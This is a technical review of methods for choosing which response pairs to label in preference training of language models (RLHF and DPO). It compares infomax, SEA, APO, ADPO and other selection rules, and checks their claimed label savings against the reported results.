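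The online results also depend on having a separate reward model. When the team instead updated the language model directly from the labels, the best version improved somewhat on offline training but could not compete with the version that had a reward model. One advantage of a reward model is that it can score any number of new responses, so each label stays useful after its own batch.

### What the tenfold figure contains

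With fewer than 20,000 labels, the complete system matched the win rate of offline training on 200,000, a saving of more than a factor of 10 at that win rate. The paper's projected factor of 1,000 at a million labels is an extrapolation of the same comparison beyond the data.

Offline training differs from the complete system in much more than how it chooses pairs. Asghari and colleagues tested two intermediate methods, which help separate the effects of these differences.

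| | Offline | Periodic | Online, random pairs | Online, infomax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes the compared responses | Original | Updated every 25,600 labels | Updated every 64 labels | Updated every 64 labels |
| Pair sent for labelling | Random | Random | Random 2 of 16 | Highest variance of 120 pairs |
| Affirmative nudge | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairs used to train the language model | Random | Random | Labelled pair, plus best and worst by predicted score | Labelled pair, plus best and worst by predicted score |
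| Final layers of the reward model | Linear | Linear | Linear | Small network, plus ensemble |

Moving from offline to online training changes three things at once: the compared responses come from the current model, the nudge prevents collapse, and the language model learns from the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. The periodic method does little to help separate these effects at 20,000 labels, because it collects its first 25,600 labels exactly as offline training does.

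The last two columns provide the fair test of selection, because both methods generate 16 responses per prompt and infomax gets no additional text to learn from. The reward models differ slightly, but the team found that replacing the linear layer with a small network did not improve the other methods. Any difference in results therefore comes mainly from how each method chooses pairs.

Asghari and colleagues plot the learning curves of all four methods but state a factor only for infomax against offline training. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, describes online training with random pairs as helping without closing the gap. The selection factor is therefore above 1, and its size depends on how many labels the online random baseline needs to match offline training on 200,000. If infomax needs 20,000, the tenfold saving could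 divide in any of these ways:

| Labels needed by online training with random pairs | Factor from online training | Factor from selection |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 80,000 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 160,000 | 1.25 | 8 |

The last row fits the paper poorly, because the paper reports that all three alternatives do much better than offline training. A selection factor between 2 and 4 is compatible with everything the paper states, as are somewhat lower or higher values. The tenfold figure can't be used to estimate the labelling saved by choosing informative pairs.

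Some of the selection gain may come from avoiding comparisons between equivalent responses. In a reading-comprehension example from Asghari and colleagues, the lowest-variance pair consists of two almost identical sentences, while the highest-variance pair reaches the same conclusion through different explanations. If 12 of 16 responses to a short question give one answer and 4 give another, a random pair has a 60% chance of containing the same answer twice, and a label on such a pair gives little information about which answer is right. Always choosing a pair with different answers would make labels on such prompts up to 2.5 times as useful. A simple rule based on text similarity could choose such pairs without an ensemble, but it was not among the four methods.

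Selection could also help the language model directly. The language model is trained on the labelled pairs, so a pair with very different responses gives it a clearer contrast to learn from, even if the reward model gains nothing. The experiment measures both effects together. That is enough for a developer who only wants a better language model, but it doesn't show whether the gain comes from the information in the labels.

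The paper's results are also hard to replicate exactly. The prompts and simulated annotator are internal to Google, and the researchers say they did not aim to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

### A separate test against online random pairs

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), from researchers in Singapore, reports a label-saving factor, which the Google paper does not. Its system, SEA, reached the same win rates as online training with random pairs using between a fifth and a half as many queries, a saving factor of 2 to 5. Both methods used DPO to update the language model.

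The experiments in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* start from three open Pythia language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. An open-source reward model acts as the annotator and always chooses the response it scores higher. For each prompt, the current language model writes several responses. SEA selects the first of the pair by a Thompson draw, picking one member of its reward-model ensemble at random and taking the response that member scores highest. It selects the second by infomax, taking the response whose comparison with the first has the highest variance across the ensemble.

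SEA beat online training with random pairs at all three model sizes, and it also did so with two alternatives to the DPO loss. It was still the most efficient method when GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, labelled the pairs instead of the reward model.

The factor of 2 to 5 includes a second source of savings. SEA trains the language model on a mixture of the annotator's labels and labels that its own ensemble supplies at no cost. To separate the two, the researchers tested several versions of the 1B model:

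| Version | How it picks pairs | Who supplies the labels that train the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online DPO | At random | Annotator |
| SEA without its own labels | With the ensemble | Annotator |
| Full SEA | With the ensemble | Annotator and ensemble |

Each version learned faster than the one above it. Selection therefore helped without the ensemble's labels, but by less than the full system's factor suggests. No version combined random pairs with the ensemble's labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much those labels would have helped a passive method.

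A second set of versions used the reward model to pick the best of several responses at test time. When the same components were trained in both versions, choosing pairs actively again did better than choosing them at random. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of selection, because the baseline also had a trained ensemble to improve its final answers. A version modelled on Dwaracherla and colleagues' system, with a fixed language model, stopped improving once its reward model had converged. This supports the idea that the fixed language model limited the 2024 results.

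Asghari and colleagues put the gains from active exploration in earlier work at two- to fivefold. SEA's results are consistent with that range, and the Google system's selection factor may well fall within it too. However, the Google experiments used much more varied prompts, and summaries of Reddit posts may offer fewer chances to ask about something new.

### Why infomax lost in 2024 and returned in 2026

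Infomax ended far behind double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment, but largely the same team used it for their main result in 2026. The 2026 paper doesn't compare the two, so it doesn't show that infomax had become the better rule. Several differences between the 2024 and 2026 systems could have favoured infomax, though.

The most important difference is probably that the language model improved during training in 2026. It then produced fewer bad responses for infomax to select for labelling, and infomax had less need for a separate preference for good responses.

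The reward model was also used differently. In 2024 it picked the best of 100 responses, so the ranking of the other 99 did not affect the result. In 2026 it picked the best and worst of 16, and the language model trained on these two as well as on the labelled pair. Identifying bad responses therefore became useful, and the reward model learns to do this better when infomax chooses the pairs than when a rule compares only likely winners.

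A third difference is the size of the ensemble. If the members' predictions are independent and roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 47% of the true variance with 10 members and 14% with 100. A rule that picks the highest of 4,950 noisy estimates will often choose a pair whose variance is overestimated. This problem is much smaller with 120 more accurate estimates. Dwaracherla and colleagues found little improvement beyond 10 members, but they tested this with double Thompson sampling, which doesn't use variance estimates, so infomax might have gained more from a larger ensemble.

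*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* has the most direct evidence on whether updating the language model changes the ranking. The researchers compared three rules in a system that did update it:

| Rule | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Favourite of a random ensemble member | Favourite of another random member |
| SEA's standard rule | Favourite of a random ensemble member | The one with the most uncertain comparison with the first |
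| Pure uncertainty | Both from the pair with the highest variance in score difference | |

During training, double Thompson sampling showed the annotator the best responses and pure uncertainty the worst. The trained model's own responses, however, were best under SEA's standard rule, followed by pure uncertainty, and improved most slowly under double Thompson sampling.

The first measure matters to a chatbot company that asks its users to compare two answers, because those users want both answers to be good. A developer who pays annotators cares only about the second. Dwaracherla and colleagues evaluated their system on the final quality of its responses, so their result conflicts with this one unless the frozen language model explains the difference. The researchers suggest that double Thompson sampling does worse here because it tends to compare two good responses of similar quality. Such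 comparisons are less informative and produce small updates in DPO.

Pure uncertainty selects pairs by the variance of the score difference, while infomax uses the variance of the predicted preference. Suppose two ensemble members predict score differences of 4 and 8 for one pair, and −1 and 1 for another. Pure uncertainty picks the first pair, although both members already give the same response at least a 98% chance of being preferred. Infomax picks the second, for which they predict 27% and 73%. The experiment may therefore understate how well infomax would do with a language model that learns.

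### Counting both information and reward

Asghari and colleagues call their method information-directed exploration, and also call it information-directed sampling. In bandit theory, information-directed sampling is a family of rules that weigh how much information a choice would provide against how good the choice is. Asghari and colleagues' 2026 rule maximises only variance. Training the language model accounts for quality by making better responses more common among the candidates.

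Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, put both parts into one formula. Their algorithm chooses the policy, meaning the rule for generating responses, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward of }\pi] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, I(\text{target};\,\text{data collected with }\pi)$$

The first term is the policy's expected reward given the labels so far. The second is the mutual information between the data it would collect and a learning target, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that information. Each query compares one response from this policy with one from a fixed baseline policy.

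If the learning target is a full description of how the world behaves and what people prefer, the algorithm wastes labels on details that don't affect which policy is best. Qi and colleagues therefore group environments in which nearly the same policies do well, and the algorithm learns only which group its environment belongs to. This addresses the likely weakness of infomax in the 2024 experiment.

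They prove a limit on regret, the total reward lost over $T$ comparisons by not using the best policy from the start. If each response counts as a single action and the reward is linear in $d$ known features, the main term in the bound is

$$2\sqrt{d\,T\,\log K}$$

where $K$ measures how many meaningfully different reward functions are possible. Divided by $T$, the average loss per comparison shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from slow-growing terms. Halving the guaranteed loss therefore takes about four times as many labels.

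The theorem limits how badly the algorithm can do but gives no equivalent figure for random pairs, so it can't be used to calculate how much labelling the algorithm saves. It also assumes that the algorithm's beliefs eventually concentrate on the truth, which may not hold for an ensemble of small networks. Qi and colleagues propose an approximate version that standard reinforcement learning methods can optimise.

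Other researchers add a bonus to the training objective so that the language model writes more exploratory responses. Zhang, Tang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Data-dependent Exploration For Online Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* that such bonuses often depend on averages over the current model's responses, which are hard to estimate from the few preference labels available during training. Choosing pairs by ensemble variance has a similar weakness at the start of training, when the ensemble's members disagree only because of their random initial weights.

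## Choosing prompts and pairs for direct preference optimization

Most of the online systems described so far used an ensemble of reward models to choose comparisons, whereas most selection methods for DPO take their scores from the language model itself. Several groups have reported since 2023 that selecting by these scores beats random selection, but a larger 2026 test of one of the earliest methods found no consistent gain.

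### Early gains on small models

Muldrew and colleagues tested their entropy and margin scores on two tasks. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters completed film reviews from IMDB, and the labeller preferred the more positive review. A Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and judged the trained models on 1,024 test prompts per evaluation.

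In each round, the program drew 4,000 prompts for IMDB or 2,048 for TL;DR, and the current language model wrote two responses to each. GPT-4 then labelled the 128 pairs with the highest scores. After each round, the researchers reset the language model to its original weights and trained it on all the labels so far. The random baseline followed the same steps, including the use of the current model's responses, but with 128 random pairs, so any difference in results comes from selection.

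The table gives win rates averaged over nine random seeds. The comparison responses came from the original model on IMDB and were human-written summaries on TL;DR.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Entropy, then margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| IMDB | 256 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| IMDB | 512 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| IMDB | 768 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
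| TL;DR | 128 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| TL;DR | 256 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| TL;DR | 384 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| TL;DR | 512 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

On IMDB, margin selection reached a win rate of 0.87 with 512 labels. Random selection reached 0.84 with 512 labels and 0.88 with 768, so by linear interpolation it needs about 700 labels to reach 0.87, which gives a label-saving factor of about 1.4. With 256 labels, margin selection reached 0.82. The same calculation shows that random selection needs about 450 labels to match that, which gives a factor of 1.75.

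Selection can't save any of the first 128 labels, because every margin is zero before training starts. Leaving these labels out for both methods raises the factors to 1.5 and 2.5.

The TL;DR results are harder to convert into a saving in labels. With 512 labels, margin selection had a win rate of 0.60 and random selection 0.56, a gap about 2.7 times its standard error. Random selection never reached 0.60, so the saving factor at that level is known only to be above 1. Margin selection reached 0.56 with half as many labels as random selection, which suggests a factor of 2. However, random selection was already at 0.55 with 256 labels, so an error of one percentage point would remove most of that saving.

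Selecting by entropy alone did about as well as selecting at random. Adding entropy to the margin score helped slightly on IMDB but not consistently on TL;DR. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

They also checked whether the model was often confidently wrong, which was their reason for selecting large margins. Random batches covered the range of predicted probabilities fairly evenly, while margin batches contained many pairs on which the model confidently favoured the response that GPT-4 rejected. This supports their reasoning, but only for the first few hundred labels, because the experiment stopped at 768 labels on IMDB and 512 on TL;DR. A model that has learned from many more labels should make fewer such errors.

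### A case in which random prompts fail

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can leave a trained system with a large error. Their proof uses an artificial case in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of two features.

There are $N$ prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Let $z$ be the difference in features between the two, and $\theta^*$ the true weights. All prompts but one are ordinary, and the last is exceptional:

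$$z_{\text{ordinary}} = (1,\,0), \qquad z_{\text{exceptional}} = \Big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big), \qquad \theta^* = \alpha\Big(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

The better response scores $\alpha/2$ points higher on every prompt. Suppose the developer labels $T$ random prompts, where $T$ is much smaller than $N$. The exceptional prompt is probably not among them. If $\alpha = 2\ln(N-1)$, annotators choose the better response with probability $1 - 1/N$, so all the labels probably agree.

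If the length of the weight vector is limited to $\alpha$, the best fit to these labels is $(\alpha, 0)$, which puts all the weight on the first feature. It picks the better response to every ordinary prompt and the worse response to the exceptional one. This happens with probability at least $1 - 2T/N$. With $N = 10{,}000$ prompts and $T = 100$ random labels, the probability is at least 98%, and the response picked for the exceptional prompt is 9.2 points worse than the alternative.

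Active Preference Optimization (APO), the algorithm Das and colleagues propose, selects for labelling the pair whose estimated reward difference is most uncertain. In this example, all pairs start out equally uncertain. One label on an ordinary prompt reduces the uncertainty about all the other ordinary prompts, so APO chooses the exceptional prompt either first or second. If annotators choose the better response both times, one label on each kind of prompt is enough to recover the true weights.

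The theorem concerns the error on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is only about 0.001 points, because the system still picks the better response on 9,999 of them. Most experiments measure a win rate on randomly drawn test prompts, which would almost never detect this failure. The result matters more to a developer who needs reliable answers to rare prompts, such as questions about an unusual drug interaction.

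The example also assumes that ordinary prompts all have identical features. Real prompts vary, so labels for randomly chosen prompts usually give some information about rare ones too. The proof shows that random selection can fail badly, but not how often real data resemble this artificial example.

Das and colleagues also prove that APO's worst-case error shrinks roughly in proportion to $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the number of labels. The constant $\kappa$ is large when some preferences could be almost certain, because such labels carry little information about the exact weights. In the example with 10,000 prompts, $\kappa$ is about 100 million. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantee falls below the 9.2-point error only after more than four million labels, although APO finds the exceptional prompt with its first or second label.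 The two theorems therefore can't be combined to calculate the factor by which APO reduces labelling.

Das and colleagues trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning rather than DPO. On IMDB reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the labels for a pool of 5,000 pairs. A reward model trained on 250 selected pairs was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs, so selection reduced the labels needed by a factor of more than 8. A GPT-2 model trained with 500 selected labels also won 60% of comparisons against one trained with 2,000 random labels. These savings are large, but the labels depended only on positive sentiment, and a reward model for general conversation has much more to learn.

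Their other experiment used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They deliberately built a training pool with more pairs of similar quality, so that random choice was likely to do badly. Pairs with a reward difference of less than one point made up 56% of the pool, compared with 43% of the original data. When each model was trained on 2,000 labels, the one trained on selected pairs won 60% of comparisons against the one trained on random pairs. An ordinary pool might have produced a smaller advantage.

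### A saving that came from the model's own labels

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, report that their method, ADPO, outperforms standard DPO with about half the labels. They start from a version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter language model, that has not yet had preference training, and select pairs from a public dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs.

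ADPO computes the same implicit reward margin as Muldrew and colleagues but uses it in the opposite way. When the margin is below 1.5, the model gives its favoured response less than an 82% chance of winning, and the program uses the dataset's label. When the margin is larger, the program treats the model's own prediction as the label, which is called a pseudo-label. (The published formula has the inequality the other way round, but the description and the label counts, which rise with the threshold, show that ADPO queries small margins.)

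The researchers measured the average score on six standard benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness:

| Training | Labels used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, part-way through the pool | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full pool | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

The claim that selection halves the number of labels needed compares 32,000 labels with 62,000. But standard DPO had already achieved 96% of its improvement after 35,700 labels, so most of the second half of the pool added little even without selection.

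The last row tests selection alone, discarding the pairs with large margins instead of giving them pseudo-labels. This did slightly worse than standard DPO with fewer labels. Ji and colleagues conclude that pseudo-labels are crucial to the method. Their results therefore support training on a model's own confident predictions, but give no evidence that labelling uncertain pairs is more useful than labelling random ones.

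The benchmark average is also a weak measure of preference learning. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than full DPO on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but about 0.3 points lower on average across the other five benchmarks. The researchers tried four thresholds and highlighted the one that scored best on these same benchmarks. They don't report variation between training runs, so ADPO's 0.35-point lead in the overall average could be chance.

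### Gains from exploration and gradient scores

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose prompts for which the value of the best response is uncertain. For each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, they estimate upper and lower bounds, $U(x,y)$ and $L(x,y)$, on the probability that it beats a typical response from the initial model. The prompt's score is

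$$\max_y U(x,y) - \max_y L(x,y)$$

If one response has bounds of 0.6 and 0.9 and another has bounds of 0.5 and 0.7, the score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Uncertainty about a response that is clearly worse than the others doesn't raise the score. The bounds come from dropout. For each chosen prompt, the program compares the response with the highest upper bound to a random response from the initial model.

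Das and colleagues object to choosing one response at random because the other might almost always win, and the label would then provide little information. This objection is strongest for random text, since a response from the initial model is usually plausible and its comparison with the chosen response can still be close.

The main experiments covered eight combinations of model and dataset, using GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled the pairs, and GPT-4o judged the results. The baseline chose prompts and responses uniformly at random. In each step, the program selected 32 of 96 prompts.

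Mehta and colleagues report improvements of more than 13% over baseline methods, and that selection did better than random choice, especially late in training. They describe the results as noisy because they could run only a few random seeds. With so few runs, the largest gain among eight experiments probably overstates the typical gain. On a dataset of *Jeopardy!* questions, neither method improved the win rate much, but selection taught the model to decline slightly more of the questions it would have answered wrongly.

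*Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on gradients. Because the label isn't known in advance, the method considers the DPO update that would follow from each possible label. It then divides the average size of the two updates by their standard deviation. Investors use a similar measure, the Sharpe ratio, to compare an asset's return with its risk.

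The DPO gradient shows which pairs have a high ratio. Let $p$ be the model's predicted probability that the first response wins. The size of the update is proportional to $1-p$ if the first response wins and to $p$ if the second wins. If both labels are equally likely, the average is proportional to $1/2$ and the standard deviation to $|2p-1|/2$, so

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{1}{|2p-1|}$$

The ratio is 1.25 at a prediction of 90%, 5 at 60%, and grows without limit as the prediction approaches 50%. The size of the gradient cancels out, so the ratio doesn't depend on how much the two responses differ. By this calculation, the method ranks pairs in the same order as uncertainty sampling. A second version weights the two labels by the model's predictions, and its ratio is also highest near 50%.

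Belakaria and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets of human preferences, with models that included Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B. Using less than 18% of the available pairs, it improved win rates against the datasets' preferred responses by up to 5% over the baseline. Because this comparison held the labelling budget fixed, it does not measure how many labels the method saves.

Muldrew and colleagues select pairs with large margins, while Ji and colleagues favour small ones, as do Belakaria and colleagues. Both rules could help at different stages of training, but they can't both pick the most informative pairs from the same model at the same stage. Ji and colleagues' result without pseudo-labels also weakens the case for small margins.

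Two other methods come closer to estimating information gain. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton et al., 2025) adapts D-optimality to DPO. According to Zhao and Jun, the method has guarantees on the error in the model's logits. In DPO, the logit of a pair is the difference between the implicit rewards of its two responses. If we treat this difference as linear in the language model's last-layer weights, the Fisher information has the same form as for a reward model.

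*ActiveDPO* (2025) uses gradients of the implicit reward, which describe how a small change in each parameter would affect the prediction. These gradients can therefore include uncertainty in the earlier layers, which a last-layer method leaves out. But for a 7-billion-parameter model, each gradient has 7 billion entries and a full information matrix would have 7 billion rows and columns, so a practical method needs to use fewer parameters or compress the gradients.

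### The 2026 retest

Oh and colleagues compared Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule, entropy followed by margin, with random choice on four newer models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). They tested harmlessness and helpfulness using Anthropic's data, and general instruction following using UltraFeedback.

Before preference training, each model learned to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset. In each step of online DPO, the current model wrote several responses to each prompt, one of the two rules chose pairs, and a judge labelled them. Both rules had the same labelling budget. Training ran for 625 steps of 64 pairs, and each pair was used in four updates. This implies about 10,000 labels, roughly 13 times Muldrew and colleagues' largest budget.

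The judges were a small reward model based on DeBERTa; Skywork-Reward-V2, a stronger reward model; Beaver-7B, a reward model designed for safety; and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. In each experiment, the same judge was used to label the training pairs and to measure the trained model's win rate against the model from before preference training. The researchers also measured general ability by the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

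They report 27 comparisons between the two rules, each with three random seeds. Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 and selection in 10. In six of those 10, random choice had lost more than nine points of benchmark accuracy on average, which suggests that at least one of its runs had collapsed. In the other four, selection's win rate was higher by two percentage points or less.

The GPT-5 judges gave the clearest results:

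| Task | Model | Judge | Random | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

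Random choice did better than selection in all six comparisons, by an average of almost eight percentage points. With the 7B model, selection ended close to 50%, so training on about 10,000 labels had barely improved the starting model. The difference between the two methods was larger than the variation between seeds. With the full GPT-5, for example, the standard deviations were 0.1 points for random choice and 0.9 for selection.

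Oh and colleagues describe the improvement over random choice as negligible, but in these results selection did worse than random choice. If the win rate under random choice rose steadily, it reached selection's final level with fewer labels, so the label-saving factor at that level was below 1. The selection rule also made each round take about 20 times as long.

### Collapsed runs

Oh and colleagues found one setting in which selection appeared to help. Training Gemma-2B for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 with DeBERTa, while training on selected pairs hardly changed it. They suggest that selection may protect fragile models from collapse.

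In one logged Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the model collapsed into giving empty responses. At the start, 16 sampled responses averaged 206 characters. After 200 steps the average was 59, and 10 of the 16 were empty. From step 500 all 16 were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%, apparently because the safety judge scored empty responses above many of the original model's answers. Such a win rate can't be used to measure a label saving, because the model has stopped doing its task.

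The full results make the protective effect less convincing. In seven of the 27 settings, at least one of the rules lost more than nine points of accuracy on average:

| Task | Judge | Model | Change with random pairs | Change with selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | −11.5 | −0.9 |
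| Instructions | Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | −10.4 | −0.7 |
| Instructions | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | −9.4 | −9.5 |
| Instructions | Skywork | Gemma-2B | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Instructions | DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Selecting pairs avoided the large loss seen with random choice in four of the seven settings and made no difference in two. In the remaining setting, selection led to a large loss and random choice did not. On the instruction task, Gemma-2B lost about as much with selected pairs as with random ones.

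Most of these averages probably reflect a single bad run. For Gemma-2B with the Beaver judge and random pairs, the standard deviation across three runs was 15.9 points. An average of −9.6 with that spread is consistent with two runs near zero and one that lost about 28 points. If a third of runs collapsed like that however the pairs were chosen, there would still be a 30% chance that none of the three runs with selected pairs collapsed. Across all the experiments, the averages suggest that roughly six of the 81 runs with random pairs collapsed, compared with three of the 81 with selected pairs, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

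### Whether the model's own responses make selection unnecessary

Oh and colleagues suggest two related reasons for their result. Modern language models have already learned so much that preference training only needs to adjust their behaviour slightly. The responses also come from the current model, so even random pairs are relevant to what it needs to learn, and selection may add little.

The second reason is plausible, because training on fresh responses does save labels, but it doesn't explain why selection did worse than random choice. If the available pairs were about equally useful, selection would tie with random choice. Selection lost all six comparisons that used GPT-5 judges, which suggests that it picked pairs that were less useful than average.

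Earlier experiments also found gains from selecting among the current model's responses. Muldrew and colleagues found them using the same two-stage rule, and the SEA system beat online DPO with random pairs even when it trained only on the annotator's labels. Those studies used older models, and modern training could have removed the advantage, but Asghari and colleagues also found that infomax did better than random pairs from the current model when they used a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their system had a separate reward model and an ensemble, so the remaining difference may lie in the acquisition score or the training method.

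The margin score may explain part of the loss, because it relies on the model being confidently wrong. If later training reduces the model's error rate to 10% on pairs with a margin of 3, the average weight of those pairs in the DPO gradient falls to 0.14, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no margin. Most of the labelling budget would then go to comparisons the model already predicts correctly, and each label would change the model very little.

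This explanation fits both studies. Selection saved labels in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, which ended after a few hundred labels, but did harm in the retest, which used about 10,000. The explanation also fits the win rates near 50% for the 7B model. Oh and colleagues do not report how often the model was wrong on the selected pairs, which would test the explanation directly.

The entropy filter may also have contributed. It favours prompts with long or open-ended responses, so the model may be trained on few of the other kinds of prompt in the test. The retest used entropy and margin only in combination, so we can't tell which of them hurt performance. The two studies also used different training methods. Muldrew and colleagues restarted from the original weights after every 128 labels and trained for at least 50 passes over the data, whereas Oh and colleagues trained continuously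 and adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

The retest is good evidence against using this two-stage rule with about 10,000 labels on models of this size. It is much weaker evidence about selecting for information gain, because neither entropy nor margin is an estimate of information gain. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method and that others might behave differently.

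A direct test of their explanation would vary the responses and the score separately. One set of runs would use fresh responses from the current model, and another would use stored responses from the initial model. Each set would compare random pairs with pairs chosen by the two-stage rule and by an ensemble or D-optimal score. If fresh responses make selection unnecessary, no score should beat random choice in the first set. If the two-stage rule is the problem, the ensemble or D-optimal score should still beat random choice there.

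## Informative pairs compared with pairs of very different quality

A label gives a reward model little information if the model could already predict it, but the same label may still be useful for training a language model. In 2026 Melikidze and colleagues used one pipeline, ActiveUltraFeedback, to compare nine rules for choosing response pairs, and trained the same language model on each resulting dataset. The Infomax rule tied for last. The best datasets paired a good response with a poor one, so most of their labels should have been easy to predict.

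### One pipeline for nine rules

In the main experiment, 30 open-weight language models each write a response to each of about 60,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The models come from 12 families and have between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, so the responses vary widely in quality. Each selection rule picks one of the 435 possible pairs of responses for every prompt, so the datasets differ only in which two responses they compare.

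The pipeline handles 64 prompts at a time:

1. An ensemble of 20 small networks scores the 30 responses to each prompt, using features from a frozen Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Each response gets an upper and a lower bound, one or two standard deviations from its average score.
2. The selection rule picks two responses.
3. A judge, the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, rates both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average wins.
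4. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far.

The researchers then use the finished dataset, without the ensemble, to train two new models. Both start from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that has had no preference training. They train one with DPO and test it on four benchmarks, covering school mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and general chat (AlpacaEval 2). They train the other as a reward model and test it on RewardBench 2. The experiment can therefore show whether the same labels suit both DPO and reward modelling.

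Five of the nine rules use the ensemble. Three of these come from research on dueling bandits: infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, which looks for a response that beats its rivals even under pessimistic estimates. The other two are new. Four rules ignore the ensemble:

- Random choice picks any two responses.
- The UltraFeedback rule asks the judge to rate four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the other three.
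- MaxMin asks the judge to rate all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs the responses of two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and counts the larger model's response as the winner without asking the judge.

### The delta learning hypothesis

DeltaQwen and the two new rules are based on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that a language model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the delta, even if it already writes responses as good as either. Specifically, it proposes that for some natural preference pairs, imitating the better response would not improve the model, but preference training on the pair would make the model's responses better than that one.

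Geng and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment where quality meant the number of bold section headings in a response. Their starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote 5.9 headings on average.

| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, prefer one response with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

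Imitation training moved the model towards writing three headings. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it wrote 81, far more than any response in the data had. The example also shows a danger, which is that DPO can push a feature further than anyone wants.

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on general ability. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter version and always labelled the larger model's response as better. GPT-4o's judgments matched these labels 80.5% of the time. DPO on these pairs raised Tulu 3 8B SFT's average score across 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tulu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o annotation, raised the average to 63.0.

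They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Two teachers label random inputs, and a student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's answers. Where the teachers agree, their effects cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the student's weights move in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

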